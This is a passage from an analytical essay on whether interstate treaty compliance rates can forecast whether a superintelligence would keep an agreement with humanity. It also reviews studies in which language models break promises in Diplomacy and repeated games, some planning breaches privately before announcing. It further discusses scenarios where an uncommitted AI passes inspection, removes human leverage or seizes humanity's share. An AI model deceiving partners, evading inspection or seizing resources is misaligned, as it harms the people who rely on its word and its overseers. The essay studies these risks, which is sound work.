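Hájek thinks we no longer need to ask what the probability of a single case really is once we treat conditional probability as basic. Compliance has one probability given that the party is a state and another given that it is a superintelligence, and we needn't look for a further probability that depends on no description. He concedes that we still have to ask which of these probabilities we should act on.

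If Hájek is right, the reference-class problem can't by itself discredit the inference from treaties to AI. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% chance of success has also chosen a reference class, and so has anyone who gives a probability that a superintelligence will betray us. A critic therefore needs an objection that applies to the inference from treaties to AI but not to the surgeon's estimate.

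A good objection is that nobody has tested a judgement about which features of a superintelligence matter to whether it keeps agreements. Surgeons judge that age and heart disease matter to survival and eye colour doesn't, and they have tested such judgements on a great many patients. Hájek didn't intend his argument to answer this objection, and it doesn't.

Treating p as only a degree of belief doesn't help either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), which builds on Hájek, argues that the real difficulty is understanding which objective considerations ought to constrain our degrees of belief. People who ignore the treaty record take a position on that question, as do people who rely on it.

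### Ignorance is hard to write down

Some people who dismiss the record go further and say that any probability remains open. It is surprisingly difficult to turn this into numbers.

Suppose we express our ignorance by spreading our belief evenly over every value of p from 0 to 1, where p is the chance that the AI complies in a given year. The average is 0.5, so we have already said that it is as likely as not to comply in the first year. We have also said something about the long run. If p stays the same and the years are otherwise independent, the chance of fifty years without a breach is p⁵⁰, and its average is

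∫₀¹ p⁵⁰ dp = 1/51,

or about 2%.

Somebody else might spread their belief evenly over the chance of compliance for all fifty years. They would put that chance at 50% on average, which implies an average yearly chance of 50/51, or about 98%. Both people claim to know nothing, yet the first thinks fifty years of compliance is very unlikely and the second thinks it is as likely as not.

One can avoid choosing a single prior by using a range of probabilities. But someone who starts with the whole range from 0 to 1, and allows every possible prior, can't learn from experience. However many promises the AI keeps, some of those priors weight betrayal so heavily that the chance of compliance stays near zero. The statistician Peter Walley's model avoids this by limiting how much weight the priors carry against the evidence. After the AI keeps all of n promises, the range runs from n/(n + s) to 1,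 where s sets the limit. With s = 2, ten kept promises give a range from 83% to 100%. But ignorance gives no basis for choosing s, and the formula treats early promises as exchangeable with later ones, which is very doubtful for an AI that is growing more powerful.

These difficulties don't refute the more modest claim that r is uninformative. We can ignore the treaty record and estimate p from other evidence, such as how developers trained the AI. But the difficulties do mean that ignoring the record doesn't give us a neutral starting point.

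### Learning about causes instead of rates

We can learn little from states' compliance record about how often the AI would comply and still learn something about why parties comply. One theory is that strong parties keep their promises only while the other side has leverage. Another is that parties that plan far ahead tend to become reliable and stay that way. If the AI would comply 1% of the time under the first theory and 60% under the second (both numbers are invented), and we find the theories equally plausible, we should expect it to comply 30.5% of the time.

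Suppose we now learn that states keep 75% of their promises overall. If most of their partners had leverage, both theories predict a figure like this about equally well, so our estimate stays at 30.5%. Suppose we then learn how states treated partners that had lost all their leverage, and this record is nine times as likely under the first theory as under the second. We should then give the first theory a probability of 90%, and our estimate for the AI falls to 6.9%. If the evidence had favoured the second theory just as strongly, the estimate would have risen to 54.1%.

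We assumed only that the same theory might be true of both states and the AI, without treating them as exchangeable. The no-informative-prior view is right that the overall rate was useless here, but the pattern behind that rate was still useful.

The closest real evidence is Leeds's finding that states were more likely to break wartime commitments if their power had changed since signing. It is weaker than the invented evidence because it is a correlation, it covers losses of power as well as gains, and few of the partners had lost all their leverage. A critic can also reject the shared assumption and say that a theory about governments needn't be true of machines. To answer that, we need to know when a cause found in one population will operate in another.

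### Can we carry a mechanism across?

Scientists face this question whenever they test a chemical on animals. Aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. The philosopher Daniel Steel describes in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) how researchers decided which animal was the better guide to humans. They compared how the three species process the poison and found that human livers resembled rat livers more closely at the stage where rats and mice differ.

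Steel was responding to what he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good model for humans, we need to know that the mechanism is the same in both. But if we understood the human mechanism that well, we wouldn't need the rats. He answers that we can check only the stages of the mechanism where the species are likely to differ.

Nancy Cartwright emphasises that a cause usually produces its effect only when other conditions are in place. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie discuss a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about nutrition, and a similar one in Bangladesh that did much less good. In many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled how the family shared its food, so teaching the mothers changed little. Reputation could similarly fail to restrain an AI. It restrains a state partly because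 other states can respond to a broken promise, and a superintelligence might have no equals to respond.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out mathematically when a result is transportable, meaning that we can carry it from one population to another. In a simple case, the populations differ only in how common some condition z is. We can then take the rate at each value of z from the first population and weight it by how common that value is in the second:

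p = Σ P(keep | z, state) × P(z | AI).

Let z be whether the other side has leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states keep 85% of their promises to partners with leverage and 35% of their promises to partners without it. If 80% of the occasions involve leverage, their overall rate is 75%. If people had leverage over the AI on only 5% of occasions, the formula would give

0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.375,

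so we would predict 37.5% for the AI instead of 75%.

The formula is valid only if the AI would behave as states do under the same leverage. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in a causal diagram, marking every variable whose causes might differ between the two populations. The formula still holds if only leverage is marked, because the weights correct for that difference, but it fails if compliance itself is marked, perhaps because the AI has no sense of honour. Deciding where the marks go requires knowing something about superintelligences, which brings us back to Steel's circle.

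We could in principle use a causal model to pick the right reference class. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the reference-class problem by restating the propensity theory using Pearl's approach. Even if it succeeds, we would still need a causal model of the AI. Steel's solution to the extrapolator's circle is also harder to apply here, because it requires examining the target, as toxicologists do with human livers, and we can't examine a superintelligence.

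However, we need to know much less about a superintelligence to apply some of the mechanisms that explain how states behave. Powell's model of shifting power assumes only that each party compares what it would get by fighting with what it would get by bargaining. It doesn't depend on voters, ministries or human feelings. So if we think a superintelligence would pursue its goals competently, we have some reason to expect that it would be less likely to keep a promise if we lost leverage over it. But we can't use the model to estimate how much less likely. We couldn't apply the 35% to a superintelligence either, because that figure also reflects whatever honour or caution led some states to comply when nobody could punish them.

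### Three rival records

If states are a poor comparison, the main alternatives are treaties between colonisers and indigenous nations, promises between people in laboratory games, and the behaviour of current AI models.

| Record | What it matches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate alliances | No reliable court, high stakes | Many promises to fight, no party that outgrows all the others |
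| Colonial treaties | A promisor that grows much stronger, a promise to leave something alone | Human promisors, early dependence on the weaker side, no agreed count |
| Laboratory promises | No punishment after the other side has acted | Human promisors, small stakes, stable power |
| Present AI models | A promisor that developers trained | Any great power over people |

Colonial treaties match the promise in the running example best. In 1868 the United States ended a war with the Sioux and their allies by closing its forts along a disputed trail and recognising a large reservation that included the Black Hills. The Sioux had just shown that they could make those forts very hard to hold. In 1874 an army expedition reported gold in the hills, and in 1877, after another war, Congress took the hills. The bargain lasted while the Sioux could fight effectively and the land seemed worth little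 to the government.

Even this case is hard to turn into a rate. It is a failure if we count by treaty, but if we count by year, the government might get credit for several years of compliance. Colonial treaties don't appear to have a published compliance rate comparable to those for alliances. The stronger party here also had an internal institution that could rule against it, which an AI might lack. In 1980, more than a century after the Sioux had lost the power to resist, the Supreme Court upheld an award to them of more than $100 million, which they refused because they wanted the land.

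Laboratory games fit a different part of the problem. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had one player decide whether to trust another. The second player, if trusted, could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first an expected $10. With no communication, 44% of the second players chose the generous option. When they could first send the other player a message, 67% did, although not every message contained a promise. Christoph Vanberg found in 2008 that people were more likely to act generously toward someone they had made a promise to than toward a stranger who had received the same promise from someone else. This suggests they cared about keeping their own word, not just about disappointing somebody.

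These results count against the idea that parties keep promises only when the other side has leverage, since the first player had none left. But the results may depend on a human sense of honour, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that even among humans, not every culture keeps deals with strangers and foreigners. Giving up $4 is also a small sacrifice compared with giving up a tenth of all resources.

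### Do AI models keep their promises?

Of these classes, only current AI models are neither human nor run by humans. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often these models do what they said they would.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances that no rule enforces, and then submit their moves at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four general-purpose language models, with no special training for the game, broke their promises when each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and a second checked whether France's next moves fulfilled them. On average, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between.

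The averages combine kinds of promise that the models broke at very different rates. The models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units. The AI's promise to leave humanity's share alone is more like a promise of neutrality, so the overall rates may exaggerate how often these models would break such a promise. The mix of promises doesn't explain much of the difference between models, though. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

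The measurements are rough. Duffy and colleagues compared several AI judges on fifty messages and found that they agreed 84% of the time. The game engine also rejected 6% to 14% of the moves that models submitted in the main benchmark, so some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. A promise about the next move is also very different from a promise with no end date.

In *When Agents Lie*, five agents played repeated games of ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately planned a move, publicly announced a move of its choice, and then acted. Depending on the game, Claude-Opus-4.6 departed from its announcements in 0% to 61.9% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama-4-Maverick in 10.2% to 98.6%. The paper describes a single model as ranging from 0% to 98.6%, but that range combines Claude's minimum with Llama's maximum. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents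 had privately planned over 90% of the breaches before making the announcements.

| Experiment | Setting | Share broken |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues | Diplomacy, four models | 35.2% to 51.2% of promises |
| *When Agents Lie* | Six repeated games, three models | 0% to 98.6% of announcements |
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | Six one-shot games, nine models, assigned announcements | 56.6% on average |
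| Sajja and colleagues | Simulated catering contracts | 16% to 90% of games |

Some of these figures have little to do with betrayal. In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the games in *When Agents Lie*, five diners split a restaurant bill and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. Llama departed from its announcement 98.4% of the time, but mainly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. This left the other diners better off than if it had kept its word.

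When Claude and GPT agents played this game together, at first they announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it, so their rate of broken announcements had fallen to zero, but nobody was better off. States can likewise improve their compliance rates by signing treaties that require nothing new of them.

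Models also seem less likely to break an announcement when doing so harms others. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, models broke their announcements in 72.9% of cases where they could gain by doing so without hurting the group, but in only 38.4% of cases where they could gain at the group's expense. Most of their written reasoning showed little sign that they noticed they were going back on anything. If a model doesn't see an announcement as a promise, its record in these games isn't good evidence of how it would treat something it did see as a promise.

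Non-binding announcements can still change what models do. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models in four repeated games and found that exchanging messages beforehand mostly made each model's behaviour steadier. Steadier behaviour isn't necessarily honest, because a model can cheat consistently. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models divided a shared pool of resources, and neither was rewarded if together they took too much. When the models' goals conflicted, they avoided taking too much in 21.8% of rounds without communication and 69.5% with it.

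Yao and colleagues also found that models sometimes lost track of what they had agreed. Similar incompetence is also common in the contracting experiments. In one highly unpredictable environment, only three of the nine model pairings that Sajja and colleagues tested negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. *Empty Commitments* (2026) looks for agents that promise what they can't deliver, by checking whether they made a software call that would enable them to keep their promises. A superintelligence would rarely fail for reasons like these.

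### From present models to a superintelligence

Failures from incompetence should become rarer as AI improves, which would make present models less reliable than their successors. But people can still switch present models off or retrain them, so these models may also behave better than later ones would. We can't tell from the overall rates which effect is larger.

There isn't a clear trend to extend either. Duffy and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it broke promises, but they tested only four models, too few to reveal a relationship unless it is strong. Developers also replace models every few months and change how they train them, so a rate measured on one version may not apply to the next. *When Agents Lie* warns against using its rates as estimates for deployed systems outside the conditions it tested, and a superintelligence is much further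 from those conditions than any deployed system.

The prompts in *When Agents Lie* told each agent to make a strategic decision to maximise its outcome. The models might also have behaved much better under different instructions, as in the contracting experiments. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that trained honour would fail in a superintelligence, even a perfect record from present models would be weak evidence that a superintelligence would keep its agreements.

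Present AI models don't give us a more usable rate than states do. Their results vary from 0% to 98.6% between games, a wider range than the published rates for alliances. They are more useful for testing causes, because researchers can change one condition and run the same model again, which isn't possible with a historical case such as the United States in 1868.

Some of the results resemble the historical pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to break its catering contracts at the last payment, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold. This is weak support for the idea that AIs, like governments, are more likely to break agreements once the other side loses its leverage. But the breaches fell sharply when the instructions changed, so leverage can't be the whole explanation.

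A more direct test would let a model make a promise while it was weak and then make the model strong. Diplomacy is well suited to this because some players come to dominate the board. Duffy and colleagues found that most models increasingly rated the other players as enemies as they gained territory, with Claude Opus 4 as the exception. A follow-up could check whether the models also broke more of their earlier promises as they grew. If they did, we would have better evidence that the mechanism applies to AI, although a model that wins a board game still can't stop its developers from switching it off.

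## How could a forecaster use the rates?

Someone deciding whether to make an agreement with a superintelligence needs a probability that it will keep the agreement, or at least a range, before philosophers have solved the reference-class problem. The treaty record is one of the few relevant things that anybody has counted. Forecasters in other fields often use counts like this for reference-class forecasting, in which they predict how a new case will turn out from how similar past cases turned out, and largely ignore its details.

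### Where the method works

The idea comes from psychology. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished evidence about a case itself, such as the plot of a new novel, from evidence about similar cases, such as how well novels usually sell. They argued that people give too little weight to the second kind. One result is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because each possible delay is unlikely and they overlook how likely at least one delay is.

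Kahneman himself once made the mistake of ignoring how similar projects had turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. When somebody asked the team's curriculum expert about similar projects, the expert recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

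Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for the British Department for Transport. The forecaster chooses a class of completed projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For roads, the class contained 172 projects, and 80% of them went over budget by no more than 32%. Planners who want an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore add 32% to their own estimate.

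The procedure seems to have helped. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, reports that Britain beat its target for the share of projects finished within budget by 12%, while the United States, which didn't use the method, missed its target by 17%. But the two countries may differ in many other ways, and it is easier to stay within a budget that has been raised. The result shows that the additions were large enough to meet the target, but they may have been larger than the projects needed.

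The method needs many similar cases whose outcomes are known. Companies are a good subject because there are enough past cases to keep only the most similar ones. In 2024, *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* used an algorithm to choose the 1,073 past cases most like Amazon, about 1% of a pool of almost 110,000. Only about one in five of them had grown as fast as the most optimistic of 43 expert forecasts predicted for Amazon.

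Forecasters who lack such a pool sometimes mix several classes. Nobody has built a fleet of fusion power plants, so, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), cost estimators combine data from nuclear fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. Mixing them makes some sense because the estimators are predicting percentage cost overruns rather than costs. Kahneman and Tversky recommended this kind of change of units, since a percentage overrun depends on how realistically people plan, which matters in every kind of project. We could try the same with promises by comparing how far compliance falls among states, companies and colonial governments when the other side loses its leverage, but somebody would first have to collect the data.

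Kahneman and Tversky also thought that some problems were "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. They said an expert facing such a problem has to rely on evidence about the case itself. An agreement with a superintelligence looks at least as unusual as either example.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

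People who debate the future of AI often call reference-class forecasting the "outside view" and reasoning from the details of a case the "inside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that "outside view" now covers too many things. He has heard people use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction. He estimates that only about 20% of its uses involve a reference class, and thinks the other uses benefit from a good reputation that reference-class forecasting earned.

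He also rejects the argument that we must take the outside view of an AI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thinks this is backwards, because the method would be useful if there were past takeoffs to compare. He still favours using real reference classes, but he would call a comparison an analogy if it had few cases or weak similarities.

By this standard, the treaty record is a reference class for the next alliance but only an analogy for a superintelligence. It has a reasonable number of cases, but they aren't similar enough to an AI's agreements with humans to support an "outside view" estimate that a superintelligence would keep 41% of its promises.

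Defenders of base rates can reply that people who ignore them also have a poor record. Flyvbjerg cites a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and that group gave ratings 20% lower. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers, perhaps because they think they have nothing to learn from other projects.

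This is a good reason to be suspicious when someone planning a railway says it is unique. It is a weaker reply to someone who says a superintelligence is unlike a state, because the managers were wrong about projects that did have close precedents. The warning applies better to people who hope to strike a deal with an AI, since they are also planners and may overestimate how likely their plan is to work.

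### Discounting the record

A forecaster who thinks the treaty record is partly relevant could give it less than full weight. We can try this with Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data on defence pacts, in which states kept their promises in 42 of 102 tests.

Suppose that before seeing the data we think every compliance rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Mathematically, this is like having already seen one promise kept and one broken. If we then count each treaty test as a fraction a of a test, our estimate is

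(1 + 42a) / (2 + 102a).

| Weight on the record | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full (a = 1) | 41% | 32% to 51% |
| One-tenth (a = 0.1) | 43% | 18% to 70% |
| None (a = 0) | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |

Giving the tests less weight hardly changes the estimate but makes the interval much wider. Even a forecast about states should probably give them less than full weight, because they aren't independent. For instance, Storm finds that the same alliances were more often tested repeatedly after 1945.

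The choice of period affects the estimate more than the choice of weight does. At one-tenth weight, the estimate is 25% using the tests from 1945 onward and 58% using the earlier ones.

Discounting the treaty record is a sensible way to express uncertainty about how much it tells us, but it can't express a belief that the AI is more or less reliable than states. Whatever weight we choose, the estimate stays between 41% and 50%. If someone discounts the record heavily because they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that the AI would break its promise, their estimate of compliance will be higher than if they had taken the record at face value.

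The forecaster could fix this by starting from a more pessimistic prior. If they begin as though they had seen one promise kept and nine broken, their estimate is 10% when they give the treaty record no weight, 26% at one-tenth weight and 38% at full weight. This prior expresses their view, but its pessimism comes from their beliefs about AI, not from the treaties.

Discounting differs from another adjustment that Kahneman and Tversky recommend. When a publisher's impressions of manuscripts predict sales poorly, the publisher should move each forecast towards the average for books of that type. Knowing little about a book is then a reason to rely on its class, provided the class is the right one. If we doubt that a superintelligence belongs in the same class as states, knowing little about it is no reason to move our estimate towards 41%.

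### Bounds when the record may not apply

When we discount, we assume that every rate is equally likely where we lack knowledge. We can avoid that assumption by leaving what we don't know unspecified.

Let w be the probability that the AI would comply at the states' rate r. If it wouldn't, let its compliance rate be q, about which we claim to know nothing. The overall probability of compliance is

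wr + (1 − w)q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between wr and wr + 1 − w. If r is 0.5, for example, the range is 10% to 90% when w is 0.2, and 40% to 60% when w is 0.8.

| States' rate (r) | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.95% (defence pacts after 1945) | 3% to 83% | 7% to 57% | 11% to 31% |
| 41.18% (all 102 tests) | 8% to 88% | 21% to 71% | 33% to 53% |
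| 50% (all types of commitment) | 10% to 90% | 25% to 75% | 40% to 60% |
| 74.5% (specific obligations to 1945) | 15% to 95% | 37% to 87% | 60% to 80% |

The range is always 1 − w wide, so better treaty data can shift it but can't narrow it. A forecaster who gives the treaty record only a one-in-five chance of applying would learn little from finding out which published rate is correct, because switching from the lowest rate to the highest moves both ends of the range by only 12 percentage points.

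The 41.18% rate alone shows that the AI will probably break its promise only if the top of the range is below 50%, which requires the record's relevance, w, to be above 0.85. With the 13.95% rate, w has to be above 0.58. Few people who have thought about the differences between states and a superintelligence would put w as high as 0.85.

Most people also have an opinion about q, and this is usually what they disagree about. With w = 0.2 and r = 41.18%, someone who thinks an AI unlike states would always cheat (q = 0) gets 8%, while someone who expects it to have a lasting, trained commitment and puts q at 0.95 gets 84%. They could reach these different forecasts while both accepting everything the alliance researchers have found.

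### An estimate built from causes

A forecaster who wants a single figure has to assume something about q, and should probably base that assumption on what would make the AI comply. This is like carrying a causal mechanism from one population to another, but with separate guesses for the parts we can't learn about from treaties. The research on strategic circumstances reported by IGCC gives some reason to count leverage as one of those parts. We add the AI's goals and people's ability to verify those goals.

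Every input here except the treaty rate is invented. The result is the chance that the AI keeps its promise the first time it is seriously tempted to break it.

1. Of the AIs that developers might build, 20% have a lasting commitment to their promises.
2. People inspect an AI before releasing it. The inspection catches half of the uncommitted AIs and wrongly rejects a tenth of the committed ones. Of every 100 AIs, 18 committed and 40 uncommitted ones pass, so the chance that a released AI is committed is 18/58, or 31%.
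3. A committed AI keeps its promise 95% of the time, whether or not people have leverage.
4. There is a 10% chance that people still have leverage when the temptation comes. If they do, an uncommitted AI complies at the states' rate of 41.18%. If they don't, it complies 2% of the time.

An uncommitted AI therefore complies about 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.4118 + 0.9 × 0.02), and the overall estimate is

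0.31 × 0.95 + 0.69 × 0.06 ≈ 34%.

The table shows how the 34% estimate changes when we vary one input at a time. The estimate isn't reliable enough to use as a forecast, but it is useful to see which inputs it depends on.

| Input | Low value | High value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs with a lasting commitment | 5% | 50% | 14% to 63% |
| Uncommitted AIs that inspection catches | 10% | 90% | 24% to 68% |
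| Chance that people have leverage | 0% | 50% | 31% to 44% |
| Treaty compliance rate | 13.95% | 74.5% | 32% to 36% |

Switching from the lowest published treaty rate to the highest changes the estimate by only about four percentage points. A forecaster with limited time would do better to study how to inspect AIs than to work out whether 14% or 75% is more accurate for states.

This result assumes that people probably have no leverage. If they were certain to have it, the same range of treaty rates would move the estimate from 39% to 81%. So the treaty record could matter a great deal for an agreement that the AI has to carry out while people can still withhold something it needs.

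The calculation treats the inputs as independent, which they may not be. An uncommitted AI has more reason than a committed one to remove people's leverage over it, so people might have leverage mainly over committed AIs, which don't need it. If the chance of leverage over an uncommitted AI were 1% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall from 34% to 31%. The larger danger is that an uncommitted AI learns to pass inspection. If inspectors flagged only a tenth of uncommitted AIs, the same share as of committed ones, the estimate would be 24%.

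An estimate built from causes is also an inside view, so Kahneman and Tversky's warning applies to it. We gave a committed AI a 95% chance of keeping its promise, but this may depend on several things going right. The commitment might have to survive retraining, the design of a successor, a large rise in capability, pressure from rival AIs and a situation that nobody foresaw. If it has an independent 95% chance of surviving each of these, its chance of surviving all five is only 77%. People hoping for an agreement are likely to miss some of these risks.

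### One test or a hundred years

The three methods estimate how likely the AI is to keep its promise on one occasion, but people need it to keep the promise every time. If the AI has a 98% chance of complying each year and the years are independent, the chance that it goes a century without a breach is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

For people to have a 90% chance of getting through the century, an AI would need about a 99.9% chance of complying each year.

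The difference between passing one test and keeping an agreement over the long run matters less for alliances because they are rarely tested. After 1945 there was about one test for every four defence alliances, so even if states failed 86% of them, most alliances had no recorded violation. An alliance that would fail its first test can last for decades if nobody attacks. The AI's promise can be tested without an outside attack, so it might face more tests in a year than most alliances ever do.

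A forecaster also can't tell from a yearly rate how the breaches are spread over time. If 98% of AIs would keep their promise in the first year, every AI might have the same 2% risk each year, or 2% might break their promise immediately and the rest never break it. An AI's chance of going a century without a breach is about 13% in the first case and 98% in the second. A forecaster who watched many AIs would see about 98% complying after one year in both cases. After ten years, about 82% would still be complying in the first case, compared with 98% in the second.

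However, people may not get ten years of evidence from AIs that could safely cheat. Ten years of compliance by one AI would also tell us much less than ten years of compliance by a hundred, because even an AI with a 2% chance of breaking its agreements each year would usually comply for ten years.

### When one breach is the last

A compliance rate gives every occasion the same weight. That is reasonable if the injured party can recover, as states often can after an ally breaks a commitment, but it can be badly misleading if a single breach ends the agreement for good.

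Ranking AIs by their average compliance rate can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one AI withholds everything it owes people in 10% of years, but always resumes delivery the next year. Another AI has only a 1% chance of breaking its promise each year, but when it does, it takes humanity's share permanently. The first AI has a compliance rate of 90% and delivers, on average, 90 years' worth of resources in a century. The second has a 99% chance of complying in any year that the agreement is still in force, but it delivers only 63 years' worth on average, and there is a 63% chance that people have nothing left by the end of the century.

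Flyvbjerg faced a milder version of this problem with budgets. A government that funds many roads can use the savings on some to cover the overruns on others, so he thinks it can plan for a 50% chance of an overrun on each, which means adding 15% to the estimate. For a single project with no other source of money, he recommends planning for a risk of only 10% to 20%, and getting the risk down to 10% means adding 45%. An agreement with a superintelligence is like the single project, except that more money couldn't fix a failure.

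How safe is safe enough depends on what people would lose and on what happens if they refuse. Suppose a kept agreement would be worth 1 to people, a broken one would cost them 9, and refusing would leave them at 0. If p is now the chance that the AI keeps the agreement for good, signing is the better choice when

p > 9(1 − p),

or when p is above 90%. None of the published treaty rates is that high, so even a forecaster who applied them directly to the AI would refuse, whichever one they chose.

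But refusing may also be dangerous, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a reckless competitor whose superintelligence would destroy everyone. Let s be the chance that people avoid this loss of 9 if they refuse. Refusing is then worth −9(1 − s), and signing is the better choice when

p > 0.9s.

If s is 30%, people should sign if they think the AI has more than a 27% chance of keeping the agreement. A forecaster who used the rate for defence pacts after 1945 would still refuse, while one who used the rate for all 102 tests would sign. So it would matter very much which rate the forecaster chose and whether it applied to the AI at all.
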